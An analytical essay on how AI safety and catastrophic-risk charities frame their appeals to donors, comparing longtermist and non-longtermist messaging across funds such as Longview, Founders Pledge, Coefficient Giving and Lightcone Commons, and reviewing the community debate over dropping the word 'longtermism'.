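The managers launched the fund early so that Americans could give before the end of the tax year, and they asked supporters to spread the word privately but not to post links in public. For some time afterwards, the fund's home page said it had made no grants. The person who had described it as a fund for non-longtermist friends also thought the fund had not yet found a product that could grow.

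The ARM Fund does not appear to have published how much it has raised. The few visible signs of public support are small, such as a supporter's birthday fundraiser that had raised $120 from two people on the donation site that hosts the fund's appeal. The fund must have received much more than that, because it is among the funders of the first Lightcone Commons round. But if most of its money came from a few wealthy people who already knew the managers, that money would be little evidence of whether the AI appeal reaches strangers.

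One small donor gave a reason for donating that the fund's managers might have hoped to hear: "I want to ensure that my son has a future."

The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund was unusually frank about displacement on its donation page. It expected some of its applicants to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund as well, and told donors that their gifts would free some of that fund's money for other work, including biosecurity. Suppose the ARM Fund gives an AI safety researcher $50,000 that she would otherwise have received from the Long-Term Future Fund. If the Long-Term Future Fund then spends its $50,000 on pandemic preparedness, existential risk work has gained $50,000 but AI safety has gained nothing. A donor who gave because she fears AI, and who doesn't much care about pandemics, has reason to object.

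### A fund designed for both kinds of donor

Fundraisers can also make both arguments at once. Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages technology entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn from their companies, set up its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund for "both longtermists and non-longtermists". In announcing the fund, it called protecting the long-term future one of the most important things anyone could work on. It added that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justified some of the work, and that people who cared nothing for longtermism might still want to prevent millions of deaths.

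Founders Pledge gave the example of an agreement between countries on how to handle accidents with autonomous weapons. Such an agreement could make a war less likely in the next few years and also prepare the way for later agreements on more advanced AI. Founders Pledge warned donors that other grants would mainly serve one purpose or the other.

This fund has raised far more than the Emerging Challenges Fund. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, it received $8,252,884 in 2025, bringing its total since opening to $10,926,221. The 2025 amount is about three times what it received in all earlier years combined, and more than five times what Longview reported for the same year.

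The jump probably has more to do with who the donors are than with the argument. Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs, some of whom can give a million dollars after selling a company. The fund is open to everyone, but a handful of such gifts would be enough to account for the whole jump, and Founders Pledge mentions strong funding late in the year. The fund granted only about $1.7 million in 2025 and had nearly $7.5 million left in early December, so most of the money had not yet reached anyone working on catastrophic risks.

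Founders Pledge also advertises growth of 277% and contributions of $10.8 million, but these figures cover its whole programme on catastrophic risks. According to a note in Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the total includes the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations to be spent in the future, when they may be needed more. Because that fund is strongly longtermist, the growth figure can't be credited to an appeal that plays longtermism down.

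The same page quotes two members. Jean-Baptiste Rudelle said he gave because advanced AI and tension between the great powers make this decade "uniquely decisive", and he hoped to reduce risks that could shape humanity's future. Erik Byrenius compares his giving to venture investing, with many bold bets of which a few may succeed, and mentions neither future generations nor his own safety. Neither explanation is clearly longtermist or non-longtermist, though Founders Pledge chose which members to quote, so they may not be typical.

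### Estimating the additional money

The Emerging Challenges Fund received more in 2025 than in 2023, even excluding the transfers, and its donor count kept rising. This offers some reassurance to any fundraisers who fear that donors will leave if a fund drops longtermism. A large, lasting loss of donors would probably have shown up in those totals, but new donors could easily have hidden a smaller one.

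They are much less useful for measuring a gain. Direct giving rose by about $14,000 a month, or roughly $170,000 a year. All of that is additional money only if direct gifts would have stayed at their 2023 level under the old name through two years of news about AI, and if none of the new donors would otherwise have given to a similar charity. Neither assumption is plausible. But the gain could also be larger than $170,000, because the fund might have lost donors under the old name, and some of the money that came through the Risks and Resilience Fund may have been new to the cause.

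Large donors may also give less to the projects that the fund supports, as its founders had warned. Townsend noted that these donors can include the philanthropists whom Longview advises. The cause still gains the full amount of the small donor's gift if Longview persuades such a philanthropist to spend what he saves on another project to reduce catastrophic risks, but it gains nothing if he keeps the money, however well the new name attracts small donors.

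Some grants are harder for a rich donor to replace. In 2024 Longview Philanthropy gave $733,000, over half of that year's total, to six European civil society groups invited to help draft a code of practice under the EU's AI law. Longview wanted the groups to be visibly independent of any single interest, and money from many ordinary donors served that purpose better than money from one billionaire. A name that attracts a few hundred more small donors could matter for grants like these even if it raises little extra money.

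Longview and Giving What We Can could still use their own records to estimate how many donors left because of the new name. Every past donor received the email about the change on the same day, 28 November 2023. If an unusual number of monthly donors cancelled in the following weeks, the name would be a likely cause, since neither the earlier FTX scandal nor public alarm about AI would explain a sudden loss then. Estimating how many donors came because of the new name is harder, and would have required showing some website visitors the old name and others the new one. Giving What We Can could still run such a trial with the Risks and Resilience Fund, which remains open.

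Giving What We Can may have trouble telling donors to its Risks and Resilience Fund where their money will go. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the research team approached eight possible replacements for the two closed funds, and that only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for review in 2026. Some donations that arrive from October will probably wait until the team has reviewed other funds in early 2027.

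## Which donors fund AI safety, and what reasons move them?

Public funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund supply only a small part of the money for AI safety. Open Philanthropy had given the field more than $580 million by November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice to Other* (2025). That is over 16 times what the Long-Term Future Fund granted to all its causes in nine years, and most of the $580 million came from one couple. If the choice of appeal changes total funding much, it will probably be through its effect on a few very rich people and their advisers.

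Donors' reasons for funding AI safety are hard to learn because most major donors never explain their gifts in public, and the people who speak for them are often advisers looking for clients or journalists attributing motives to them. The few donors on record talk mainly about doing as much good as they can and trusting whoever chooses the grants. Few of them mention future generations or their own safety.

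### Committed EA donors

People who are deeply involved in EA are the most likely to welcome a longtermist appeal. In the movement's 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of its resources each cause should receive, and AI risk tied for first with global health and poverty (Pedersen and Moss, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, 2025). About 35% considered AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and 15% for biosecurity.

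Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad categories. The table leaves out animal welfare and other causes.

| Share of EA's resources | More engaged with EA | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Engagement predicted these answers far better than age, years in the movement or anything else in the analysis, but the direction of causation is unclear. People may come to accept longtermism after years of reading about it, or those who find it unconvincing may lose interest in EA and stop answering its surveys. If the second explanation is right, a fundraiser who gets donors more involved in the movement won't make them more longtermist.

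The longtermist category also mixes two motives. Its full name in the survey was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who fears dying in an AI catastrophe would naturally choose it, even if she never thinks about the far future. One reader asked why AI risk should count as longtermist when so many people in EA expect it to matter within ten years. Moss replied that people who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category and less to the near-term ones. But the category's name alone could explain that pattern.

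Moss also has better evidence, from a survey question about whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, a view close to strong longtermism. People who agreed tended to give AI a higher priority, but average agreement was neutral, with one cluster in favour and another against. About 70% of respondents put AI risk at or near the top of their priorities, so many of these people probably reject strong longtermism or have no settled view of it.

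Unlike support for AI safety, support for biosecurity had no strong connection with any of the survey's philosophical statements and was about equal among more and less engaged respondents. A pandemic fund can therefore make much the same appeal to everyone in the movement, while an AI safety fund has more reason to mention the far future to its most committed supporters and leave it out for the rest. These implications for fundraising are still a guess, because the survey asked how EA should spend its money and did not ask why respondents donate.

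### Good Ventures and the donors who joined it

Cari Tuna left journalism in 2010 to work on giving away most of the fortune Dustin Moskovitz had made at Facebook. In an interview published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, she recalled that people often advised her to follow her passions. She considered that a valid approach, but thought that if every major donor took it, philanthropy would miss some of its best chances to help the most disadvantaged. The couple wanted to work out how to do the most good for the most people.

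Tuna said that AI bias and job losses deserve attention, but that Coefficient's comparative advantage lies in making increasingly capable systems safe. The article's reporter attributes the movement's interest in AI safety to the premise that we should spend money now to spare people in the future from suffering, but Tuna's own remarks about AI do not rely on that premise.

Moskovitz came closer to endorsing a non-longtermist case in his reply to Lifland's comparison of charities. He evidently took the argument seriously, but that doesn't show it is why he gives. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first support for AI safety to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone would have learned about the concern from the news. The couple's contact with EA and their own research staff explains this early start better than either framing does.

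Coefficient changed its name partly to attract donors other than Good Ventures. It directed more than $100 million from such donors in 2024, and had already directed more than twice that in 2025 when it announced the new name. A team of ten now works with outside donors and invites anyone who wants to give over $250,000 a year to get in touch.

The name Open Philanthropy hindered this for reasons unrelated to longtermism. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) reports that outsiders thought Open Philanthropy was the same as Good Ventures and often confused it with better-known organisations. Some journalists thought its staff worked for OpenAI, and some potential grantees mistook the organisation for the Open Society Foundations.

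Outside donors gave more than $300 million over roughly two years, mostly to global health. If "mostly" means more than half, all other causes together received at most about $150 million, which was split among AI safety, economic growth, farm animals and the rest. Neither of Coefficient's two big joint funds is for AI safety. One raised over $125 million to reduce lead poisoning, and the other opened with $120 million to speed up economic growth.

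The lead fund began with a donor who had previously worked with Coefficient. While looking into environmental toxins, the donor independently chose to focus on lead, then suggested a joint fund. Twelve partners eventually contributed. Coefficient had research and staff to offer, and didn't have to persuade the donor to care about children with lead poisoning.

Anna McKelvey joined the work on lead too. Her husband Jim co-founded the payments company Square, and the couple give mainly through groups of funders. Her reasons were practical. "We don't have to compete for that talent," she said, adding that they also don't have to repeat work that has already been done. Someone who gives for these reasons could just as well support AI safety if she trusted the people running the fund.

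A broad label therefore seems able to attract rich donors from outside EA, and Tuna said that most of the partners do not belong to the movement. But donors who come to an adviser that covers a dozen causes can choose any of them, and most of the money has gone to global health. Coefficient Giving acknowledged on the EA Forum that its partners' choices may differ from what its own staff would prefer.

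These figures don't show that outside donors rejected AI safety, because Coefficient's AI programme was an internal division until the renaming. Coefficient designed the lead and growth funds for several donors from the beginning. The AI programme is now the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which outside donors can join. The $300 million all came in before that change, so it doesn't show whether the new arrangement works for AI.

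Lead is also an easier cause to explain. In 2019, a study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric. After the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Nobody can measure a fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe in this way. Coefficient says that for goals like this it relies more on strategy and qualitative comparison than on cost-effectiveness estimates for each grant. A donor to AI safety therefore has to trust the grantmakers' judgement more than a donor to lead work does.

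Donors' doubt that they can find outstanding projects may be a large obstacle. According to Coefficient Giving, three in four of America's richest billionaires have so far given away less than 5% of their fortunes, and this doubt is one of the most common reasons donors give its staff for not giving more. Describing the danger differently doesn't address that doubt, but evidence of what earlier grants achieved might.

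Coefficient itself makes an economic argument for AI safety to these donors. The rewards for making AI more capable go quickly to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on other people. Companies therefore spend too little on safety, which leaves a gap for philanthropy. A donor who supports free markets can accept this non-longtermist argument without holding any view about the far future.

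Outside gifts to global health could still help AI safety indirectly if they let Good Ventures shift some of its own money to AI safety. There is no clear sign of this so far. In 2026, Coefficient raised that year's support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. In an announcement that EA Funds quotes, Coefficient called this a one-off surge and explained that it expects much more giving in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others.

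### Wealthy individuals and their advisers

Longview Philanthropy offers clients a much narrower choice of causes: AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Its website combines longtermist and non-longtermist appeals, describing challenges that could transform the world in the coming decades, "with lasting impact for centuries to come".

The endorsements on Longview's site are similarly varied. Toby Ord praises Longview for taking humanity's vast future seriously. Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, commends its practical work against biological and nuclear weapons, and Michael Specter of The New Yorker warns of a pandemic worse than COVID-19. Stacey Kline, the chief executive of Otto Intelligence, mentions "fascinating exposure to bright minds" and the chance to learn about massive challenges. Longview chose these quotations, so they are better evidence of what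 it thinks will attract donors than of what does. Its choice of Kline's suggests it thinks some donors are attracted by the people they would meet.

In 2025 Longview began advising people who wanted to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It offered them an introductory call, its best grant recommendations and access to a private Frontier AI Fund, which had raised $8.6 million since opening in late 2024. Longview asked that these donors already understand the case for giving to reduce AI risk, so their gifts aren't evidence of which framing persuades people.

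Longview Philanthropy argues for the service by pointing to funding gaps that additional donors can fill. The largest donors are unlikely to pay the full cost of some projects, and other projects can accept money only from certain kinds of donor, or would look more independent with a wider range of supporters. Longview thinks a dollar that fills one of these gaps can be several times as valuable as another dollar from an existing funder. This argument appeals to donors' wish to be useful, and works equally well whether they care about their grandchildren or the next million years.

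Longview does most of its persuading in its older service, for people who give more than $1 million a year. Staff teach these clients about AI, biosecurity or nuclear policy from whatever point they start, introduce them to experts and other philanthropists, check possible recipients and report on what the grants achieved. Longview especially wants to meet people rich enough to sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth. Clients who have gone through all this have heard much more than a slogan and have probably come to trust their adviser, so it would be difficult to isolate the effect of any one argument.

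Longview also speaks to groups, including finance professionals in December 2024 and employees of a technology company in February 2025. It said that both sessions went very well, but not how much anyone gave afterwards. Longview finds such audiences by asking its supporters for introductions, and promises to follow their advice on how to approach the people they know. People may attend more because a colleague invited them than because of the topic.

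The $50 million or more that Longview directed in 2025 is also weak evidence for any particular appeal. Longview's work covers nuclear and biological risks as well as AI, and a total of that size could have come from fifty clients giving $1 million each or from a few very large gifts.

### Founders and the people they trust

AI safety found its first major donors through a small circle of people who already knew one another. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how the field grew up alongside transhumanism, which looks forward to technology taking people beyond their biological limits. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. In 2005, it turned to the dangers of such AI.

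MIRI's lead donor was the technology investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor. Thiel thus funded both research into the dangers of advanced AI and a company whose mission was to build it. An interest in superhuman AI and acquaintance with the few people working on it could explain both the donation and the investment, whereas fear of extinction alone might explain only the donation.

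Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the field's largest donors. He has been the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Independent assessors recommend the grants, guided by Tallinn's priorities, though they sometimes support applications outside those priorities. In the 2025 round, Tallinn and the assessors estimated how much good more money would do at each organisation, and these estimates determined the size of the grants, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. A charity that wants Tallinn's money therefore has to convince several assessors as well as him.

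Oliver Habryka, who has helped develop the software behind these rounds, opened a similar platform, Lightcone Commons, to other rich donors in 2026. His announcement lists the money he expected in the first round.

| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million |
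| Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund | about $4 million |
| Two other named individuals | about $300,000 |

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 60% of this funding. Habryka describes Tallinn's giving as an intellectually diverse attempt to shape the long-term future of humanity. Most of it goes to work on superintelligent AI, but it has also paid for longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights. That sounds like a longtermist motive, although the description is Habryka's rather than Tallinn's own. Habryka, the organiser, says he knows little about the anonymous donors' giving, so the reasons behind a fifth of the money are unclear even to him.

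The platform is designed on the assumption that donors will rely on other people's judgement. Each funder can rank projects, or rank evaluators such as Yudkowsky and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and let them choose. Habryka advises funders who trust none of the evaluators to spend about ten hours reading their work and watching their debates. He suggests 50 hours for anyone who wants to choose projects directly. Someone who brings a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three hours. He says many rich people hand their giving to relatives or old friends because they find it hard to judge charities themselves.

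Small donors may behave similarly. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund stepped back, they closed it because they believed its donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended. If they were right, much of the fund's income depended on trust in its managers rather than on its name or its argument.

Lightcone Commons also makes displacement unusually easy to see. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million, a newcomer has $1 million, and both want to fund a project that needs $110,000. Tallinn pays $100,000 and the newcomer pays $10,000. Without the newcomer, Tallinn would have paid the full amount, so the project is no better off. The newcomer's $10,000 adds to AI safety funding only if Tallinn spends the $10,000 he saved on something else in the field.

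Tallinn's condition could instead make another donor's gift worth more than its face value. If the other funders had promised only $9.9 million, a newcomer's $100,000 could have released Tallinn's whole contribution. The others planned to give over $14 million, so a small gift is unlikely to be decisive in this round. Habryka expects to announce the grant recommendations around 23 October 2026.

### New fortunes from AI companies

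AI safety funding so far is small compared with what AI companies' staff and shareholders may soon give. Nan Ransohoff (2026) estimates in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that AI wealth will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Ransohoff calls the estimate napkin maths and shows each step. Americans give about $600 billion a year to all charities.

| Source | Calculation | Money for philanthropy |
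|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | an older estimate of their charitable accounts, raised for the company's growth | about $60 billion |
| Total | | about $370 billion |

If these donors spend 10% of the total each year, they will give $37 billion annually. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15%, they will give about $110 billion a year, somewhat above the top of Ransohoff's range.

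Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, doubts that even $50 billion a year will be given away. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes him pointing out that the very rich usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion in assets would produce only $4.4 billion a year in donations.

Much of this gap exists because the two rates measure different things. Allardice's 1.2% is the share of their total wealth that rich people give. Ransohoff bases her 10% on money that donors have already set aside for charity. Foundations pay out 5–9% of that money a year, and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that individuals pay into before choosing recipients, pay out 20–25%. The 5–9% rate suits the OpenAI Foundation better. The Anthropic co-founders have pledged shares they still own, so Allardice's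 rate may be more accurate for them until they sell. Applying 5% to the foundation, 1.2% to the co-founders and 20% to the employees' accounts gives roughly $24 billion a year.

All these figures depend on the value of two companies. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* finds Ransohoff's 10% reasonable but warns that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single estimate suggests. Ransohoff acknowledges that either company could fail as FTX did.

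Only part of the money would go to AI safety. A forecasting model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates that the field, strictly defined, would receive $6.84 billion a year, a little under a fifth of Ransohoff's lower figure. Nearly all of the $6.84 billion depends on the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic founders, and the model assumes that turning their shares into cash becomes much easier in 2028. If donors spend at Allardice's rate and AI safety receives a fifth of the total, the field would still get nearly $900 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave it in a decade.

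Much less is known about what these donors want than about their wealth. The Anthropic co-founders' pledge covers only how much they will give, and the company's donation matching only encourages employees to give. From her impressions of the group, Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go towards making the transition to advanced AI go well, and suggests that worry about the transition could make donors spend faster. But making the transition go well could include helping people who lose their jobs, so someone who describes their aim this way may not be thinking of catastrophe.

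The timing of gifts from AI company employees depends more on when they can access their wealth than on how an appeal is framed. An engineer who can first sell her shares in 2028 will probably start giving around then, whether or not the appeal she reads is longtermist. People at AI companies may also already know most of what an appeal says about the danger, and may instead want advice on where to give. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers report that they regularly advise new funds entering the field, and that other funders are very interested in how to spend billions from AI company employees.

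Public appeals also can't reach most of this wealth, because the OpenAI Foundation holds about 60% of it and seven people hold another quarter. AI safety fundraisers can write to Anthropic's employees, but so can fundraisers for other causes. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, for instance, argues for funding malaria nets and treatment for severely malnourished children.

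### Foundations with present-day concerns

Some large foundations fund work on AI without starting from a concern about catastrophe. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, formed a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about what Lightcone Commons would distribute annually if every quarterly round matched its first.

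The coalition announced its first $18.1 million in May 2026. It gave $3 million to the research institute Data & Society to lead a programme on AI and civic life, and set aside $10 million for an open call. It divided most of the rest into grants of $500,000. Griffin (2026) counts twelve of these in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, while Cummings (2026) counts nine in *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*. Nine is more likely, because twelve would bring the total to $19 million.

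It is unclear whether any of the $500,000 grants pay for work on catastrophic risk. Even if all nine did, they would total $4.5 million, a quarter of the round. The $3 million civic programme has a different purpose. So, at least at first, most of the coalition's money has gone to other purposes or is still open to applicants.

AI safety charities might be able to compete for some of this funding. Campos and Schiff distinguish the AI ethics movement, which focuses on issues such as discrimination, transparency and the concentration of power, from the movement to prevent extreme harm. They note that both may worry about deception and manipulation and want independent audits of AI systems. A charity that tests whether AI systems deceive their overseers could describe its work truthfully to either kind of funder.

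The funder's reasons would still affect what the charity does. A foundation concerned about discrimination might pay for tests of software that screens job applicants. The researchers could learn methods that later help them examine more dangerous systems, but would have less time for those systems now. A charity will probably have more success raising money from funders like these by fitting an existing programme than by describing the danger more stirringly.

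The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, is a clearer example of money from outside EA reaching research on catastrophic risk. It funds work on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute reports that £27 million is available from partners including Microsoft, an Australian government department and several philanthropic funds. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and has announced the first 60 recipients.

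The institute says the money will remove barriers to alignment research, such as a lack of time and computing power. In that explanation, it mentions neither future generations nor the risk of dying. The partners may have had either in mind, but they also have more ordinary reasons to contribute. OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI systems, and customers will not trust a system that its makers cannot control.

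## What is lost when longtermism is left out?

Barnes was mildly against the move from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks", though he expected it to attract more donors. His post of November 2023 lists what he thought the movement would give up, and about a dozen people replied. The exchange suggests that an AI safety charity doing technical research loses little by leaving longtermism out, while a charity concerned with how good the world will be in a thousand years could lose most of its case.

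### Killing 99% or 100% of people

Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one whose survivors could recover. Barnes worried that people who talk only about global catastrophes miss this difference, so their donors would have no particular reason to fund protection against the worst cases.

Someone who counts only people alive now will see little difference between a risk of extinction and the certain death of the same share of people. A reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence noticed that in its simplest model, a 97% chance of everyone dying is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. If the survivors can expect 1,400 more years of life, going ahead with superintelligence is better under the model in both cases, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, more than the average person has left today. The reader thought most people would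 find it abhorrent to go ahead in the second case.

A commenter who posts as titotal replied to Barnes that it is easy to imagine a virus that kills half the world, but that the virus would probably burn out before reaching everyone in bunkers, remote villages and Antarctica. Smaller catastrophes may therefore be vastly more likely than extinction, titotal argued. Another commenter, Pablo, answered that extinction is the wrong comparison, because a few thousand survivors would be vulnerable to other dangers for a long time and might never rebuild. Titotal doubted this because the survivors would still know how to read.

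Their disagreement matters even to a strict longtermist. Suppose a catastrophe that kills half of humanity is 1,000 times as likely as extinction. If humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of never recovering from it, the catastrophe is ten times as likely as extinction to destroy our long-term future, and a longtermist should worry about it more. If that chance is only 1 in 100,000, extinction is the greater worry by a factor of 100. Nobody has good evidence about the chance of recovery. The commenter Arepo thought that people in EA were far too confident about it, and that the move towards focusing on catastrophes might correct a mistake.

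The distinction matters less for AI. As Pablo noted, an AI catastrophe could involve an intelligent agent that is trying to kill everyone, and such an agent would also target people in remote places like Antarctica. For pandemics and nuclear war, the distinction can affect whether a fund pays for things like refuges for a few survivors.

Stephen Clare's compromise is to talk about care for future generations, which would preserve Parfit's distinction without using the unpopular word "longtermism." A fund that took this approach would still have to persuade donors who care mainly about people alive today.

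### A future that falls short

Humanity could also survive but achieve little of its potential. Barnes imagined that preventing extinction takes us from 0% to 1% of our potential. Going from 1% to 100% would then be worth 99 times as much, yet a fund for catastrophic risks has no obvious reason to pay for it. He feared that several kinds of work would be neglected, including reforming institutions, investing money for future donors to spend, and researching which problems matter most.

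MacAskill has since developed this argument in *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, his example assumes an 80% chance that humanity survives and that, if we do, the future achieves 10% of its possible value.

| Change | Expected share of the best possible future | Gain |
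|---|---|---|
| None | 80% × 10% = 8% | – |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% × 10% = 10% | 2 points |
| Any future we survive to see is the best possible | 80% × 100% = 80% | 72 points |

The gain from a better future is 36 times the gain from certain survival. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

The example compares the size of two problems, so a donor can learn little from it about what her money would achieve. We have some idea how to test a dangerous AI system or detect a new virus. We know much less about what anyone could do this year to make the distant future excellent instead of fairly good, and MacAskill accepts that this is the strongest argument against his view.

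Arepo agreed with Barnes that this work matters but blamed longtermists themselves for neglecting it, and MacAskill also thinks longtermists neglect it. Few funds were paying for such projects, so dropping the word "longtermism" in 2023 probably took little money away from them. The greater loss may come later, if someone finds a promising way to improve the far future and needs donors who care about it.

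Vasco Grilo, replying in January 2026, added that preventing extinction for a given period doesn't determine what happens afterwards either. He thought humanity was much more likely to die out shortly after that period than to have an astronomically valuable future. If he is right, a longtermist name gives donors less assurance than Barnes supposed.

### Whether survival is good

Some longtermists care most about preventing suffering. They might think that reducing catastrophic risk is harmful if the future contains more misery than happiness, for instance because factory farming continues indefinitely. Barnes noted that this also worries people with other moral views.

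Grilo replied that the same objection applies to preventing extinction, so it is no reason to prefer one label over the other. That seems correct, but donors are likely to ask different questions depending on the appeal. Those invited to think about the next million years may wonder whether those years will be good, while those told that a pandemic could kill their children are unlikely to. A charity that works to prevent extreme suffering in the future will find it harder to explain its work to the second group.

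### Donors who keep giving when the reasons change

Barnes doubted that reducing catastrophic risk was the best use of money if only present lives count, though the evidence on this is unsettled. If the work is worthwhile only because of future generations, and longtermism turns out to be false, impartial donors ought to move their money to helping people or animals alive today. He expected that donors recruited directly into catastrophe prevention would keep funding it instead.

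MacAskill had raised a similar concern in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He preferred promoting goals to promoting the means of reaching them, because the best means can change. People who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help animals. Campaigners of the 1970s taught environmentalists to oppose nuclear power, which he considers one of the best clean technologies. If AI progress slowed for ten years, he thought, people who had joined out of fear of AI would move on to whatever interested them next, while longtermists would look for the next best way to help the future.

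This is a more serious problem for workers than for donors. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI safety has skills, colleagues and a reputation that she can't easily take to another field. A donor who gave $500 last year can give to something else, whatever she believes about the far future. A fund's managers can also redirect her money if the fund's terms allow it. The managers of a fund for catastrophic risks could move money from AI to pandemics, but the managers of an AI safety fund could not do so without breaking their promise to donors. So the danger Barnes describes grows as the appeal becomes narrower, even if the narrower appeal raises more money.

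### Zabel's case for starting with the danger

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy made the fullest case for the other side in a 2023 post on recruitment. She wanted efforts to bring people into the field to put less emphasis on EA and longtermism and more on existential risk and the approach of powerful new technology.

Most people in the field had come to it through EA. They first learned to compare ways of helping others, then encountered the arguments about the far future, and only then reached AI and pandemics. Zabel thought that if they all forgot this history and then learned of the danger, few would choose that route for newcomers. Longtermism involves caring about beings in the very distant future, and it sounds like a concern with sustainability, which is misleading if the danger is close. Some talented people find the philosophy off-putting, and others might agree with it but then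 do something that excites them more.

She proposed telling them directly that they and their loved ones might die because a few people were doing reckless things with technology, and that it is noble to try to stop it. She argued that this message fits ordinary morality, as the many popular stories about saving the world suggest. Advances in AI and COVID-19 had also made the message more believable than it would have been ten years earlier.

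Zabel recommended a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, with many experiments, but not abandoning the older terms. She thought "longtermism" was still useful where it was the accurate word. The best evidence against her view, which she raised herself, was that surprisingly many people doing valuable work had come through EA. In 2022 she knew of relatively few full-time workers on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though this was less true a year later. One of her readers doubted that agreeing we might all die would lead people to devote their lives to preventing it, as a rich philosophy had led others to do.

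That objection is much weaker when the aim is to raise money, because donors don't have to devote their lives to the cause, and someone who is only briefly alarmed can still give. But Zabel's argument also applies imperfectly to fundraising. She wanted unusual people who would think for themselves about what to do next, whereas a donor mostly decides whether to trust the people doing that thinking.

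### Selling one reason while holding another

The objection that should trouble fundraisers most is about integrity. Barnes thought it somewhat deceptive to persuade people to do something for one reason when you want them to do it for another, without telling them. He also found it disorienting that the movement had gone from loudly celebrating longtermism to practically disowning the word, with hardly any explanation.

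Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher who is not a longtermist, replied that he was wrong about who holds which reason. She saw talking about catastrophes as a way to build a real coalition. She also pointed out that the appeal reaches people who are not impartial, since a disaster that kills most of humanity will kill most members of any group they favour.

Zabel denied that her case was mainly about public relations. She wrote that many people doing outreach already wanted to talk about AI or catastrophe but used less accurate words for historical reasons. She answered the honesty objection by raising a similar concern about general EA outreach, saying it felt a little dicey to introduce people to EA in general while fairly confidently expecting them to end up working on one particular danger.

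After Giving What We Can dropped the language of longtermism, its researcher Michael Townsend defended the new category but was unusually open about his own view. In the same reply, he said he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it.

Arepo made the harshest reply, aimed at the people who had proposed talking about existential risk. Arepo considered it very misleading to warn people that they might die, as Nanda and Alexander did, if the speaker takes seriously only catastrophes that leave almost no survivors. On Arepo's reading, people in EA would typically call something an existential catastrophe only if about 0.01% of humanity or fewer survived. That is about 800,000 people, so a disaster that killed almost eight billion could fall outside the definition. A donor who gave out of fear for her family would be astonished to learn that the charity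 had disregarded such a disaster. The criticism is unfair to Nanda, who says he cares mainly about people alive today, but it is a good warning to a longtermist who uses his argument.

A charity can honestly give donors a true and relevant reason even if its staff are moved more by another. Leaving out the other reason becomes a problem when it determines how the charity spends the money. If the charity tests AI systems for deception, both reasons support the same tests, and the donor gets what she paid for. But if the staff choose a refuge over a vaccine because the refuge protects people in the year 3000, she doesn't get what she paid for, and they should have told her how they choose.

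### The costs of keeping the label

The word "longtermism" also draws opposition, some of it backed by serious arguments. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, objects that longtermists let the number of possible future people overshadow present problems. She thinks this makes them shockingly dismissive of any disaster that humanity would survive. Her main example is climate change, which already harms huge numbers of people but ranks below AI and engineered pathogens in longtermist books.

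A fundraiser who writes about billions of deaths in the coming decades avoids only part of this criticism. Crary also objects that wealthy donors decide what counts as good with little public accountability, and that the movement flatters them as saviours without examining the economic system that enriched them. These objections would apply equally to a fund called "AI Safety" with the same donors.

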